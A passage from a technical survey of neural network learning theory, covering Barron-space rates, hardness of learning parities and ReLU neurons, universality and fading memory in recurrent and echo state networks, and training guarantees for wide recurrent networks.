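The exponent of n can be improved slightly. Specifying a Barron function of norm 1 to a root mean squared error of ε takes roughly ε^(−2d/(d+3)) bits, and with noisy labels each bit adds about 1/n to the squared error. Setting ε² equal to ε^(−2d/(d+3))/n gives a squared error of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). No learner can guarantee a better rate over the whole class. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses a similar count of well-separated functions for the smaller spectral Barron spaces.

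The constant in front of this rate may grow exponentially with d. In *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) therefore prove a slightly slower rate, n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), with constants polynomial in d. At d = 12, cutting the error tenfold takes 63 times as much data at the optimal rate and 72 times as much at the slower one.

Liu and colleagues also quote a lower bound of order n^(−1/d) for every kernel method, which would make the factor 10¹². That bound is too pessimistic for bias-free ReLU networks with uniform inputs on the sphere. An average of neurons is at least as smooth as a single neuron, so the kernel rate for one neuron, with its factor of about 46,000, applies to all such networks.

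### Boolean inputs, where everything is realizable

If every input is a list of d values ±1, every target function is realizable. For any such list z, the neuron σ(z·x − d + 1) equals 1 at x = z and 0 at the other inputs. A weighted sum of 2^d such neurons therefore reproduces any function with values between −1 and 1, and the function's Barron norm is at most 2^d(2d − 1). For d = 20, this bound is about 41 million.

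Some functions have much smaller Barron norms. The parity of k inputs depends only on their sum and alternates between 1 and −1 as the sum increases in steps of 2. A zigzag function of the sum with k − 1 interior kinks computes it and has a Barron norm below 3k². For 20 inputs, the zigzag's norm is 1,161.

Vaintrob and Hänni make the size of the cost the whole criterion for learnability, for a Bayesian learner and a different measure of cost. Their networks have fixed depth L, width m, biases and a bounded activation such as a sigmoid, and the output is an average over the last hidden layer. The prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution. After seeing noiseless labels on n uniformly random inputs, the learner draws a network with probability proportional to

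(prior probability) × exp(−m c · training loss)

where c is a constant that may grow polynomially with d.

The cost of a target is its reduced entropy. Let P be the prior probability that a random network of width m has mean squared error at most ε over all 2^d inputs. This probability shrinks exponentially with the width, and the reduced entropy is the rate:

s(ε) = lim sup of −(1/m) log P, as m → ∞

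Suppose, for example, that every hidden neuron always outputs 1 and the target is the constant 1. The network's output is then the average of m standard normal weights. The probability that it is within 0.1 of the target is about exp(−0.405m), so s(0.01) is 0.405. Dividing the negative logarithm of the probability by m gives a value per neuron, which remains meaningful at infinite width.

Now take a family of targets, one for each d. By the theorem mentioned in the introduction, the learner reaches vanishing error from polynomially many samples at infinite width exactly when it does so at some polynomial width. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that two further conditions are equivalent to this:

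- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to vanishing error.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

### Cloning and subsampling

To show that a small network implies a small reduced entropy, Vaintrob and Hänni replace each of the network's W neurons with m/W copies and rescale the weights between hidden layers so that every copy receives the same input as the original. The resulting wide network computes the same function as the small one.

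Exact copies have probability zero under the prior, so the proof allows small deviations. For each neuron it constrains only about d + W + 1 numbers, which include the average weight from each group of copies. The other weights keep their prior distribution. They hardly affect the network's output, because they sum to zero within each group and the copies in a group have nearly the same output. Each neuron's contribution to the bound is therefore polynomial in W and d, however large m becomes.

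Subsampling goes in the other direction, from the infinite network to a finite one. With one hidden layer, one can draw a few neurons from the infinite network and average them, as in the sampling argument for Barron functions. Deeper networks are harder to subsample because a hidden neuron is a function on all 2^d inputs, and the data could have changed that function slightly in a huge number of directions.

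The proof separates these directions by the eigenvalues of the layer's kernel. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 1/λ eigenvalues are at or above a cutoff λ. The small network keeps the behaviour of the sampled neurons in the directions with these large eigenvalues, and uses fresh random noise from the prior in all the others. This substitution changes the relevant averages by at most √λ times a polynomial factor. The noise cannot be dropped, because its total effect does not vanish at the mean-field scaling.

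The chance that the small network differs from the infinite one by more than a chosen tolerance at a given input falls exponentially with the number of sampled neurons. Keeping the difference within that tolerance at all 2^d inputs therefore raises the required width only by a factor of about d.

This agreement also explains why the learner generalizes. Its networks lie close to a fixed class of polynomial size, and for such a class polynomially many samples are enough to make the training and test losses close. The proof of the converse uses a network with about n neurons that memorizes n labels. Cloning this network shows that the posterior differs from the prior by at most a polynomial amount per neuron. If accurate networks are likely under the posterior, their prior probability must therefore be at least exp(−m · polynomial).

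### Finite cost and polynomial cost

Memorizing all 2^d labels takes about 2^d neurons, so every target has finite reduced entropy. Vaintrob and Hänni's introduction gives a bound of order 2^d, but their theorem proves a bound polynomial in 2^d. Most targets have large reduced entropy, because there are 2^(2^d) functions with values ±1 and, after rounding the weights, networks of a given polynomial size compute only 2^(polynomial in d) of them.

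Parities are among the minority of targets that the learner can learn from few samples, whereas a kernel method needs far more to learn them on average. With n samples, a kernel method predicts with a combination of n functions k(·, xᵢ), which do not depend on the labels. The 2^d parities are orthonormal, so the squared lengths of their projections onto the span of these functions sum to at most n. The mean squared error, averaged over all parities, is therefore at least 1 − n/2^d. Reducing it to 1/2 takes at least half of all possible inputs, or about 524,000 samples when d = 20.

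The equivalence is also coarse because the exponents of the polynomials grow in proportion to the depth L, so the bounds have no practical value for deep networks. The activation must be bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows a ReLU capped at a maximum value. The theorem bounds the number of samples, not the computing time, and gradient descent may not find the posterior.

### Targets that gradient methods cannot find

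The Barron rates have the same gap, because they assume the learner finds the minimum of a penalized training loss. Liu and colleagues note that optimization over Barron space can be NP-hard. They rewrite the problem as a convex program, but it needs separate variables for every activation pattern a neuron can have on the training inputs. For a thousand inputs that span ten dimensions, their bound on the number of patterns is about 4 × 10²⁵. In their experiments, the program was slower and less stable than kernel regression, although it had a much lower test error on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features.

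Theorists use the statistical-query model to study the limits of faster methods. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives the average of φ over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ, but has no access to individual examples. Estimating this average from data takes about 1/τ² samples. In the correlational version, the learner can query only averages of the form E[yφ(x)]. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this version, because the gradient is proportional to E[f∇f] − E[y∇f] and only the second term involves the labels.

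Zhao derives lower bounds in this model from Bessel's inequality. If φ has mean square 1, its squared correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. For all other parities, zero is an acceptable answer. A query that returns zero therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With 100 inputs and τ = 0.001, there are about 10³⁰ parities and each query eliminates at most a million. The learner therefore needs about 10²⁴ queries, even though each target has a Barron norm below 30,000.

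When y is ±1, any query φ(x, y) is a function of x alone plus y times another function of x, so queries that use the label in other ways do not help here. However, Gaussian elimination is a fast algorithm that does not use statistical queries, and it can learn parities when there is no noise. Each label gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d examples are enough to solve the system.

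Gaussian inputs do not remove the difficulty. Zhao describes hard networks whose output weights cancel in parity-like patterns. The simplest case has four ReLU neurons:

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

This function changes sign when either input does, so two such functions on different pairs of inputs are orthogonal. The same construction on k inputs, with k even, uses 2^k neurons, one for each pattern of signs. For d = 100 and k = 10, there are 17 trillion orthogonal targets, each with 1,024 neurons. If k grows like log d, the number of neurons stays polynomial in d, while the number of targets exceeds every polynomial. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound that also covers queries φ(x, y) Lipschitz in the label.

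Standard cryptographic assumptions lead to stronger conclusions. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under such assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn a single cosine neuron from noisy labels. The cosine's Barron norm is roughly the square of its frequency, so the norm is polynomial when the frequency is. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

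### One ReLU neuron, with and without realizability

All these results concern the worst target in a large class. A single ReLU neuron is easy to learn if the labels really come from one. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and y = σ(w·x) plus noise with mean zero at every x. Integration by parts gives

E[yx] = w/2

because the ReLU has slope 1 on half of the inputs and slope 0 on the rest. Twice the average of yx therefore estimates w, and its error shrinks as n grows.

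In the misspecified case for a single neuron, the labels y can be arbitrary. Let σ(w·x) be the best-fitting neuron, r = y − σ(w·x) the remainder, and opt = E[r²] the smallest mean squared error a single neuron can achieve. The vector 2E[yx] now differs from w by 2E[rx], whose length is at most 2√opt. Since the ReLU never changes faster than its argument, the neuron with weights 2E[yx] is within 2√opt of the best one in root mean square. It is therefore within 3√opt of the labels, so its mean squared error is at most 9 · opt. Approximation error can contribute to E[rx], unlike mean-zero noise, and more data does not remove that contribution.

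A bias makes this estimate much worse. If the best neuron is σ(w·x − t) and only a fraction p of inputs activate it, its average of yx is pw, and dividing by p magnifies the disturbance. With p = 0.01, the factor of 9 grows to about 10,000. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) report in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* that efficient algorithms have only recently achieved an error of C · opt + ε for every bias, with a constant C that does not depend on p.

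Their own algorithm first treats labels above a small threshold as positive examples, which turns the problem into finding a half-space and gives a rough direction for w. Gradient descent then reduces the angle θ between the estimated and the best direction. The arbitrary part of the labels can shift the gradient by an amount of order √opt, while the useful part of the gradient is proportional to sin θ. Progress stops when the two are comparable, which leaves an error of order sin²θ, or a constant times opt.

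The algorithm chooses the inputs whose labels it sees, so it needs fewer labels when p is small. For d = 1,000 and p = 0.001, it needs on the order of 2,000 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a learner that can only request labels for inputs in a random pool needs about a million labels, even for a realizable target, unless the pool is enormous.

Reducing the factor C to 1 is a different problem. Let the labels be y = h(w·x), where h is the Hermite polynomial of degree 10, scaled to variance 1. Under Gaussian inputs, h is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. Its correlation with the ReLU is about 0.022, so the best bias-free neuron lowers the squared error from 1 to about 0.999. A learner that comes within 0.0005 of this optimum must learn something about the direction w.

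*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) recounts a bound under which correlational queries need at least on the order of d^(ℓ/2) samples to find the direction, where ℓ is the lowest degree present in the labels. With ℓ = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 10¹⁵ samples. Squaring the labels would reveal the direction in this example, so it is hard only for correlational methods. The hardness results that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite for the guarantee opt + ε apply more broadly.

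| Inputs | Labels | Error guarantee | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One neuron plus mean-zero noise | Noise variance + ε | Yes |
| Gaussian | Arbitrary | C · opt + ε for some constant C | Yes |
| Gaussian | Arbitrary | opt + ε | Known to be hard |
| Arbitrary | Arbitrary | C · opt for any constant C > 1 | Known to be hard |

With unlimited computing time and bounded weights, polynomially many Gaussian samples would be enough to reach opt + ε. The approximation error has a factor of one in the usual decomposition of the risk, but a larger factor in the guarantees for fast algorithms.

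### Several neurons with positive output weights

The hard networks above rely on cancellation between positive and negative output weights. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, rules this out by requiring nonnegative output weights aᵢ, which must sum to at most 1. Each network has k ReLU neurons without biases, and its hidden weight vectors uᵢ have length one and may be arbitrarily close together.

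Positivity makes the directions visible in averages that a learner can estimate. After rescaling, the correlations of the labels with all Hermite polynomials of an even degree q form the array

Σ aᵢ uᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ uᵢ, with q factors

When the aᵢ are positive, the neurons' contributions to this sum cannot cancel each other. In the parity-like networks, the corresponding sums vanish for every degree below k. The full array has d^q entries, so Zheng's algorithm computes a compressed version one factor at a time. It then extracts candidate directions and fits the output weights by convex optimization.

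If the average label is a network in the class, the algorithm reaches a squared error of ε in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, using at most 2k neurons. For arbitrary labels, let V be the variance of the label noise and A the squared distance from the average label to the class. Zheng's second algorithm then guarantees a risk of at most

V + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε) · A + ε

The noise has a coefficient of one, while the approximation error is multiplied by more than k³. With ten neurons, k³ is 1,000, before including the constant and the logarithm.

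The factor of k³ also prevents the guarantee from extending usefully to infinite width. One can show by sampling that any infinitely wide positive network with total weight 1 is within a squared distance of 1/(2k) of some network with k neurons. Multiplying this distance by k³ gives a bound that grows with k, so adding neurons to the comparison class does not make the guarantee useful for such a target, even though the target is realizable at infinite width.

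## Universal approximation by recurrent networks

At each time step t, a recurrent network receives a list zₜ of d numbers, and its output can depend on everything it has received so far. (In this section t is not training time.) The target is therefore a map H from an input history …, z₋₂, z₋₁, z₀ to an output. For example, H might forecast electricity demand from all past temperatures. We assume that inputs are bounded and that H applies the same rule at every time step, without access to future inputs.

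The network summarizes the history in a state xₜ, a list of N numbers, which it updates at every step:

xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, zₜ), yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here F is the state map and h is the readout that produces the output yₜ. In an echo state network, the state map is one layer of neurons and the readout is linear:

xₜ = σ(Axₜ₋₁ + Czₜ + b), yₜ = Wxₜ

Practitioners usually draw A, C and b at random and train only W. *Data-Specific Hyper-Parameter Design* (Manjunath, Ortega and van der Merwe, 2026) notes that there is still no established method for choosing A.

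### Three meanings of universality

"Universality" refers to three different results about recurrent networks. One is that they can approximate a dynamical system over a finite time. A feedforward network can approximate the function F(x, z) that defines the system, and feeding the network's output back in makes it recurrent. Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993 that continuous-time recurrent networks can follow the trajectories of a dynamical system this way, and Schäfer and Zimmermann proved a discrete-time version with external inputs in 2006.

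The time limit matters because errors accumulate. Suppose the network's state map is off by at most δ in one step, and F multiplies differences between states by at most λ. After T steps the error is at most

δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

With λ = 1.1 and T = 100, this is about 138,000δ, so a final error of 0.01 requires a one-step error of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. With λ = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, so the network's error is at most 10δ for every T.

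Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, proved a second result, which covers unbounded time. For every target with fading memory and every ε > 0, some echo state network stays within ε of the target at every time step and for every bounded input sequence. The target need not be defined by a state map.

In the early 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Their activation σ(x) equals x between 0 and 1, and is 0 below that range and 1 above it. A single neuron can store a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The stack 1, 0 becomes q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The network reads the top bit by computing σ(4q − 2) = 1 and removes it by computing 4q − 3 = 0.25, which encodes the remaining 0. Two such stacks can serve as the tape of a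 Turing machine.

This construction needs exact arithmetic, because removing a bit multiplies any error in q by 4, and ten removals multiply it by about a million. The construction also does not help approximate real-valued maps. Conversely, fading memory rules out general computation, since a Turing machine can keep a bit unchanged for any number of steps.

### Fading memory and echo states

Boyd and Chua introduced the usual definition of fading memory in 1985. Given positive weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … that decrease to zero, the distance between two histories z and z′ is the largest value of wₖ|z₋ₖ − z′₋ₖ|. Two histories are close if they nearly agree in the recent past, even if they differ greatly in the distant past. H has fading memory if it is continuous with respect to this distance.

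Grigoryeva and Ortega show that, for bounded inputs, whether a target has the fading memory property does not depend on the weights chosen for past inputs, so the property does not specify how fast the target forgets. In *State-space fading memory*, Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) describe the rate of forgetting with a memory kernel, a decreasing function that limits how much a difference between two inputs can still affect the output after a given time.

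The set of all histories with inputs in a bounded closed region is compact under this distance. A continuous H is therefore uniformly continuous, and for every ε there is a K such that changing inputs more than K steps old changes the output by less than ε. Fading memory thus plays the same role for histories that continuity on a bounded closed region plays for ordinary inputs.

The largest input received so far is a target without fading memory. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a single 1 in a history of zeros keeps the output at 1, however long ago it occurred. Yet two ReLU neurons, both starting at zero, compute this target exactly for all time:

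uₜ = σ(zₜ − uₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁), vₜ = σ(uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁)

Their sum rises to zₜ when zₜ exceeds the previous sum and otherwise stays the same. Some targets that very small recurrent networks compute therefore lack fading memory.

The output of these two neurons depends on their starting values. If every input is zero, the state u = 0, v = c persists for any c ≥ 0. A network has the echo state property if every infinite input history is consistent with exactly one sequence of states, which makes the output a function of the inputs alone. The two neurons lack this property, as does the single neuron xₜ = tanh(2xₜ₋₁ + zₜ), which can stay at 0, 0.96 or −0.96 when every input is zero.

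If the state map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some λ < 1, the network has both the echo state property and fading memory. The state map of an echo state network is a contraction if the largest singular value of A, multiplied by the steepest slope of σ, is below 1. Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025), in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, list the resulting limits on the singular value for common activations, including 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Grigoryeva and Ortega point out that this condition is far from sharp.

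Echo states can also imply fading memory without a contraction. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) gives a general account of how such properties are related and shows that this implication holds whenever the set of state sequences is compact, as it is for neurons with values between −1 and 1. One proof uses the set of all pairs of an input history and a consistent state sequence, which is closed because F is continuous. If each history has exactly one consistent state sequence, this set is the graph of a function. That function is continuous because its graph is closed and it maps into a compact space.

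### Storing a window in the state

*Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (Gonon and Ortega, 2020) proves the theorem in three steps, each adding an error of at most ε/3. The activation can be any bounded, non-constant function with a limited slope.

The proof first truncates the history by setting all inputs to H before the last K + 1 to zero. By fading memory, the resulting function G of the remaining inputs is continuous and within ε/3 of H. Since G takes only (K + 1)d numbers as input, the classical theorem for feedforward networks provides a two-layer network within ε/3 of G.

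A recurrent network receives only the newest input directly, so its state has to store the other K inputs. Gonon and Ortega arrange neurons in a line of blocks. The first block receives zₜ, and at every step each block passes its contents to the next. The state consists of these blocks and the hidden layer of the two-layer network, which receives input from all the blocks.

A neuron with a bounded activation cannot copy its input exactly, but it can come close: tanh(cz)/c differs from z by at most c²/3 when z is between −1 and 1. These errors add up with each step, so an input that is 44 steps old can be off by 44c²/3. Keeping this error below 0.01 requires c below about 0.026. A pair of ReLU neurons would copy the input exactly, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z.

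Information in this network moves only forward and leaves the state after K + 1 steps. The starting state then has no effect, so the network has the echo state property and fading memory whatever the size of its weights. The 2018 proof did not guarantee this. It replaced the target with a contractive system with polynomial coefficients, then approximated that system's state map by a neural network. A function close to a contraction can still change steeply over short distances, so the resulting network may not have the echo state property.

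### Where fading memory is necessary

As in the feedforward case, uniform limits preserve continuity. So if networks with fading memory can approximate a target arbitrarily well, uniformly over all bounded histories, the target must also have fading memory.

Bainier and colleagues report that, according to later analysis, reservoir systems (recurrent networks in which only the readout is trained) do not strictly need fading memory to be universal. One such result, by Sugiura and co-authors, is that a single fixed reservoir with a polynomial readout is universal if and only if it keeps separate neighbourhoods of input sequences distinguishable in its state. *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (Roig, Muñoz and Morales, 2026) extends this result from continuous to discrete time. The targets still have to be continuous in a fading-memory distance.

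No reservoir with N neurons can satisfy the separation condition if the inputs vary freely over an interval, because a continuous map from histories of more than N numbers to states of N numbers must send two different histories to the same state. No readout can then distinguish those histories. The condition can hold for more restricted inputs. Roig and colleagues use the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, where the current point determines the whole trajectory.

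They drove a reservoir of 2,000 tanh neurons with this system and varied the strength of its recurrent connections. With weak connections, the reservoir lost information about past inputs too quickly, and with strong ones, unrelated histories became mixed together. Separation was greatest, and prediction error lowest, just below the connection strength at which small differences between states begin to grow.

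### Error bounds for contractive targets

Universality again gives no approximation rate. If all earlier inputs are zero, an echo state network's output is an ordinary two-layer network applied to the newest input, with one hidden neuron for each entry of the state. The zigzag targets from the feedforward case depend only on the newest input, so they are fading-memory maps. For every width, at least one of these targets cannot be approximated well by any two-layer ReLU network of that width.

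Approximation rates are known when the target is a state-space system with a contractive and sufficiently regular state map. *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proves an error bound of order 1/√m for networks that have about m neurons and feed their output back into the state. The internal weights are random and do not depend on the target. For ordinary echo state networks with random weights, the paper also proves explicit error bounds under a regularity condition, and universality without a rate for more general targets.

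Approximation with random weights requires a stronger condition on the target than Barron's. For a feedforward function of q inputs, one error bound for a network with m random-weight neurons is of order m^(−k/(2k+q+1)), where k is the number of finite moments of the target's Fourier transform. If the inputs are a window of 44 numbers and k = 5, the exponent is −1/11, so reducing this bound tenfold takes 10¹¹ times as many neurons.

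Gonon, Martínez-Peña and Ortega (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Recurrent Quantum Neural Network Universality*, prove both kinds of result for one family of networks. Their bound applies to targets whose state map F contracts by a factor λ < 1 and satisfies a Barron-type condition. For each component Fⱼ, the integral ∫ |ξ|⁴|F̂ⱼ(ξ)| dξ must be finite, along with some milder requirements. A quantum circuit computes each of the N entries of the state as an average of m cosine neurons. The error is then at most

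C√N/((1 − λ)√m)

at every time step and for every input history. The factor 1/(1 − λ) is the sum of the accumulated one-step errors. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the necessary number of neurons by 100. The exponent of m does not depend on the dimension, but C contains a term proportional to N + d.

The proof approximates the derivatives of F as well as its values. This rules out steep oscillations in the approximation and ensures that the network's state map is a contraction once m exceeds N²C²/(1 − λ)².

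For arbitrary fading-memory targets, Gonon and colleagues modify the circuits to limit the network's memory to a finite number of steps. This gives universality but no error bound. Similarly, for feedforward networks, continuity of the target alone gives only density, and an approximation rate follows if the target is in Barron space.

They also describe an advantage over classical recurrent networks, which is that their theorem requires F to have fewer derivatives than an earlier classical theorem does. When N + d = 12, F must have more than 10 derivatives instead of more than 15. But both conditions are only sufficient, and a classical network of cosine neurons can compute the same averages, so the weaker condition is enough for that network too. The number of qubits grows logarithmically with m, but the number of adjustable weights grows like 1/ε².

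### The cost of slow forgetting

Suppose the inputs older than L steps have a total influence of 0.9^L on the output. A window of 44 steps then leaves out about 1 percent. If the influence instead falls like L^(−1/2), the window has to be 10,000 steps long to leave out the same amount.

For a nonlinear target, the window length determines the input dimension of the feedforward problem. Guaranteeing an error of ε for every Lipschitz function of K numbers requires a width of order ε^(−K). For ε = 0.1, this is 10⁴⁴ with the short window and 10^10,000 with the long one. These figures are too pessimistic for most fading-memory targets, in which old inputs matter less than new ones.

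*On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) analyses the simpler case of linear targets and linear recurrent networks in continuous time. It concludes that long-term memory requires exponentially many neurons and slows training exponentially, and calls this the curse of memory.

The number of neurons does not always have to be so large. Take a linear target in discrete time, count the newest input as lag 1, and let the weights on lags L and beyond sum to L^(−1/2). This function is a mixture of exponentials:

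L^(−1/2) = (1/√π) ∫ s^(−1/2) e^(−sL) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

A linear neuron that keeps a fraction e^(−s) of its value at each step has a memory proportional to e^(−sL). We can therefore approximate the integral with a sum over a few neurons whose decay rates s form a geometric sequence. Twelve neurons, with s starting at 6 and shrinking by a factor of three each time, keep the output within 0.01 of the target at all times for inputs between −1 and 1. A delay line would need 10,000 neurons for the same accuracy.

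If the influence falls like L^(−ω), the necessary window grows exponentially in 1/ω, but the number of neurons in this construction grows only in proportion to 1/ω. For ω = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, the window is 10²⁰ steps and about 50 neurons are enough. However, the slowest neuron would lose less than one part in 10²⁰ of its value at each step, which is far below the rounding error of standard computer arithmetic.

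The twelve neurons can do so well because they store twelve weighted averages of past inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Singh and colleagues recall a bound by Jaeger on how much a network can store. Jaeger measures storage at each lag by the squared correlation between the input at that lag and its best linear reconstruction from the state. For independent inputs, the sum of these squared correlations over all lags is at most the number of neurons, so recovering each of the last 10,000 inputs accurately takes about 10,000 neurons.

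### Stability and state-space models

Slow forgetting also makes a network sensitive to small changes in its weights. The slowest of the twelve neurons multiplies its value by a weight of 0.99997 at each step. Adding 0.0001 to this weight raises it above 1, and the neuron's value then doubles about every 10,000 steps.

Some fragility is unavoidable for targets with this kind of memory. Suppose that a sequence of networks approaches a target, that all their state maps contract by the same factor λ < 1, and that their states and readout slopes are uniformly bounded. Inputs older than L steps then change each network's output by at most a constant times λ^L. The same bound holds for the target, so its memory must decay exponentially. Such a sequence therefore cannot approach a target whose memory falls like L^(−1/2) for any fixed λ < 1, although networks can approximate this target if λ is allowed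 to approach 1. Similarly, feedforward networks can approximate √x only if their norm grows without bound.

In 2023, Wang, Li and Li proved a more general result of this kind, an inverse approximation theorem for nonlinear recurrent networks. If such networks approximate a target stably, meaning that the approximation survives small changes to the weights, then the target's memory decays exponentially.

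Similar results hold for state-space models, a family of sequence models that includes S4 and Mamba. Their recurrences are linear in the state, and the nonlinearity comes from other parts of the network. Boyd and Chua had already shown that a stable linear system followed by a nonlinear readout can approximate a large class of fading-memory maps. Bainier and colleagues extended this theorem to nonlinear systems that are incrementally input-to-state stable, which roughly means that differences in the starting state die out and small differences in the input have small effects. Wang and Xue proved in 2023 that stacked linear recurrences with nonlinear activations between the layers are universal, but their memory still decays exponentially.

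In 2024, Wang and Li traced the memory limit of state-space models to recurrent weights that approach the boundary of stability. They proposed computing these weights from other parameters in a way that keeps them stable. In the example above, one could adjust log s instead of the retained fraction e^(−s). Changing log s by 0.01 changes the forgetting time by about 1 percent, and no value of log s makes the neuron unstable.

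State-space models are universal for fading-memory maps, but this does not give them the computational power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that models such as S4 and Mamba cannot track the order of five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements if their numerical precision grows only logarithmically in the sequence length. This task does not have fading memory, because the current order can depend on a rearrangement at any point in the past. A nonlinear recurrent network can track the order with a fixed number of neurons, since there are only 120 possible orders.

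## Training guarantees for wide recurrent networks

Universality does not guarantee that training finds suitable weights for a recurrent network. Some theorems about training assume that the target lies in the RKHS of a kernel for sequences, others compare the trained network with the best member of a simpler class, and a mean-field theorem assumes that training converges. In this section, L is the length of the input sequence x₁, …, x_L, and t again counts its steps.

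### The recurrent neural tangent kernel

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the derivative of its final output with respect to a weight has one term per step. Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the infinite-width kernel that results. For one recurrent layer and two sequences of equal length, it is

Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + Σ Sₜ(x, x′) Bₜ(x, x′), summed over t = 1, …, L

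Here Sₜ is the covariance of a neuron's total input at step t for the two sequences, Bₜ compares how sensitive the final output is to changes in the neurons at that step, and K comes from the output weights.

Pairs of different steps contribute nothing to the kernel, because at infinite width the output's responses to changes at different steps are uncorrelated. A network with separate weights for every step therefore has the same kernel, so sharing weights does not change what an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime learns from sequences of equal length. If the lengths differ, the kernel aligns the sequences at their last steps.

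We can compute the kernel by hand for a linear activation without biases, starting from a zero state. Let s be the variance of the recurrent weights times the width. The kernel is then proportional to

Σ (k + 2) sᵏ x_{L−k}·x′_{L−k}, summed over lags k = 0, …, L − 1

A target that reads one coordinate of the input at lag k has a squared RKHS norm proportional to 1/((k + 2)sᵏ). With s = 0.9, the squared norm for reading an input from 100 steps ago is about 740 times that for reading the newest one, and with s = 0.5 it is 2.5 × 10²⁸ times as large. All these targets are realizable, but the initialization determines whether their norms are moderate.

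With ReLU neurons, some simple targets are not realizable. When sequences differ only in their newest input, the network acts on that input as a two-layer network with biases, and its kernel reduces to the corresponding NTK. As shown earlier, the RKHS of that NTK excludes a single ReLU neuron if the inputs fill a region of two or more dimensions. The RKHS of the recurrent kernel therefore excludes a recurrent network in which one neuron depends on the newest input and not on the state.

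Alemohammad and colleagues also prove that the kernel changes by only about 1/√m during training if its matrix on the training sequences is positive definite. As in the feedforward case, positive definiteness lets the network fit any labels, so the theorem needs no assumption about the target. In their experiments on 56 real time-series datasets, the kernel performed better overall than classical kernels, feedforward NTKs and trained finite-width recurrent networks.

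### What realizability saves in width

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*, assume instead that the target lies in the infinite-width class. In their network each neuron feeds back only to itself, so it has an input weight vector u and a single recurrent weight w. Write θ for all the weights of a neuron and hₜ(x; θ) for its contribution to the output at step t. Near initialization, an infinitely wide network can change its outputs by

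Fₜ(x) = E[v(θ)·∇hₜ(x; θ)] for t = 1, …, L

where v(θ) is a bounded displacement of the neuron with initial weights θ. The same v has to produce the target's output at every step. This makes realizability a condition on the whole dynamical system, not on each output separately.

For such targets, gradient descent with a limit on how far each weight may move reaches a training error of ε with a width of order log(nL)/ε², apart from factors that depend on L and on the target's memory. Without the limit, the width scales with 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². Earlier convergence proofs for recurrent networks needed widths polynomial in n, with exponents as large as 100. Realizability helps because it ensures that a good displacement of the weights exists, however small the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is. The theorem bounds only the error on the training sequences.

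Changing the recurrent weight w changes the state at every step, and each later step multiplies the effect by at most |w| times the steepest slope of σ. If this product stays below 1, the total effect is bounded for any L, as with the accumulated one-step errors in the previous section. Otherwise, the bounds on width and training time grow exponentially with L.

### Comparing with the best function in a reference class

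Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, allow any distribution of inputs and labels and compare the trained network with a class of simpler functions. At position j, each coordinate of such a function's output has the form

Fⱼ(x) = Σ Φᵢⱼᵣ(wᵢⱼᵣ·xᵢ), summed over positions i < j and r = 1, …, p

The wᵢⱼᵣ are unit vectors, and the Φᵢⱼᵣ are smooth functions whose Taylor coefficients fall quickly. Every earlier input thus passes through its own small two-layer network, and the results are added.

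Let OPT be the lowest risk in this class, for a convex loss with slope at most 1. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that stochastic gradient descent on a wide ReLU network reaches an average risk of at most OPT + ε. If we subtract the lowest risk that any function can achieve, R(f*), the bound on the excess risk becomes

[OPT − R(f*)] + ε

The bracket is the approximation error of the reference class, which need not be zero, and ε covers estimation and optimization.

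The approximation error enters this guarantee with a factor of one, although achieving the same guarantee for a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs is computationally hard. The two results are compatible because the reference class here excludes the ReLU, which has no Taylor series at its kink. For every function in the class, some small change to the recurrent weights makes the network nearly compute it. The network is almost linear in such changes, so training resembles a convex problem, and gradient descent does nearly as well as the best function in the class.

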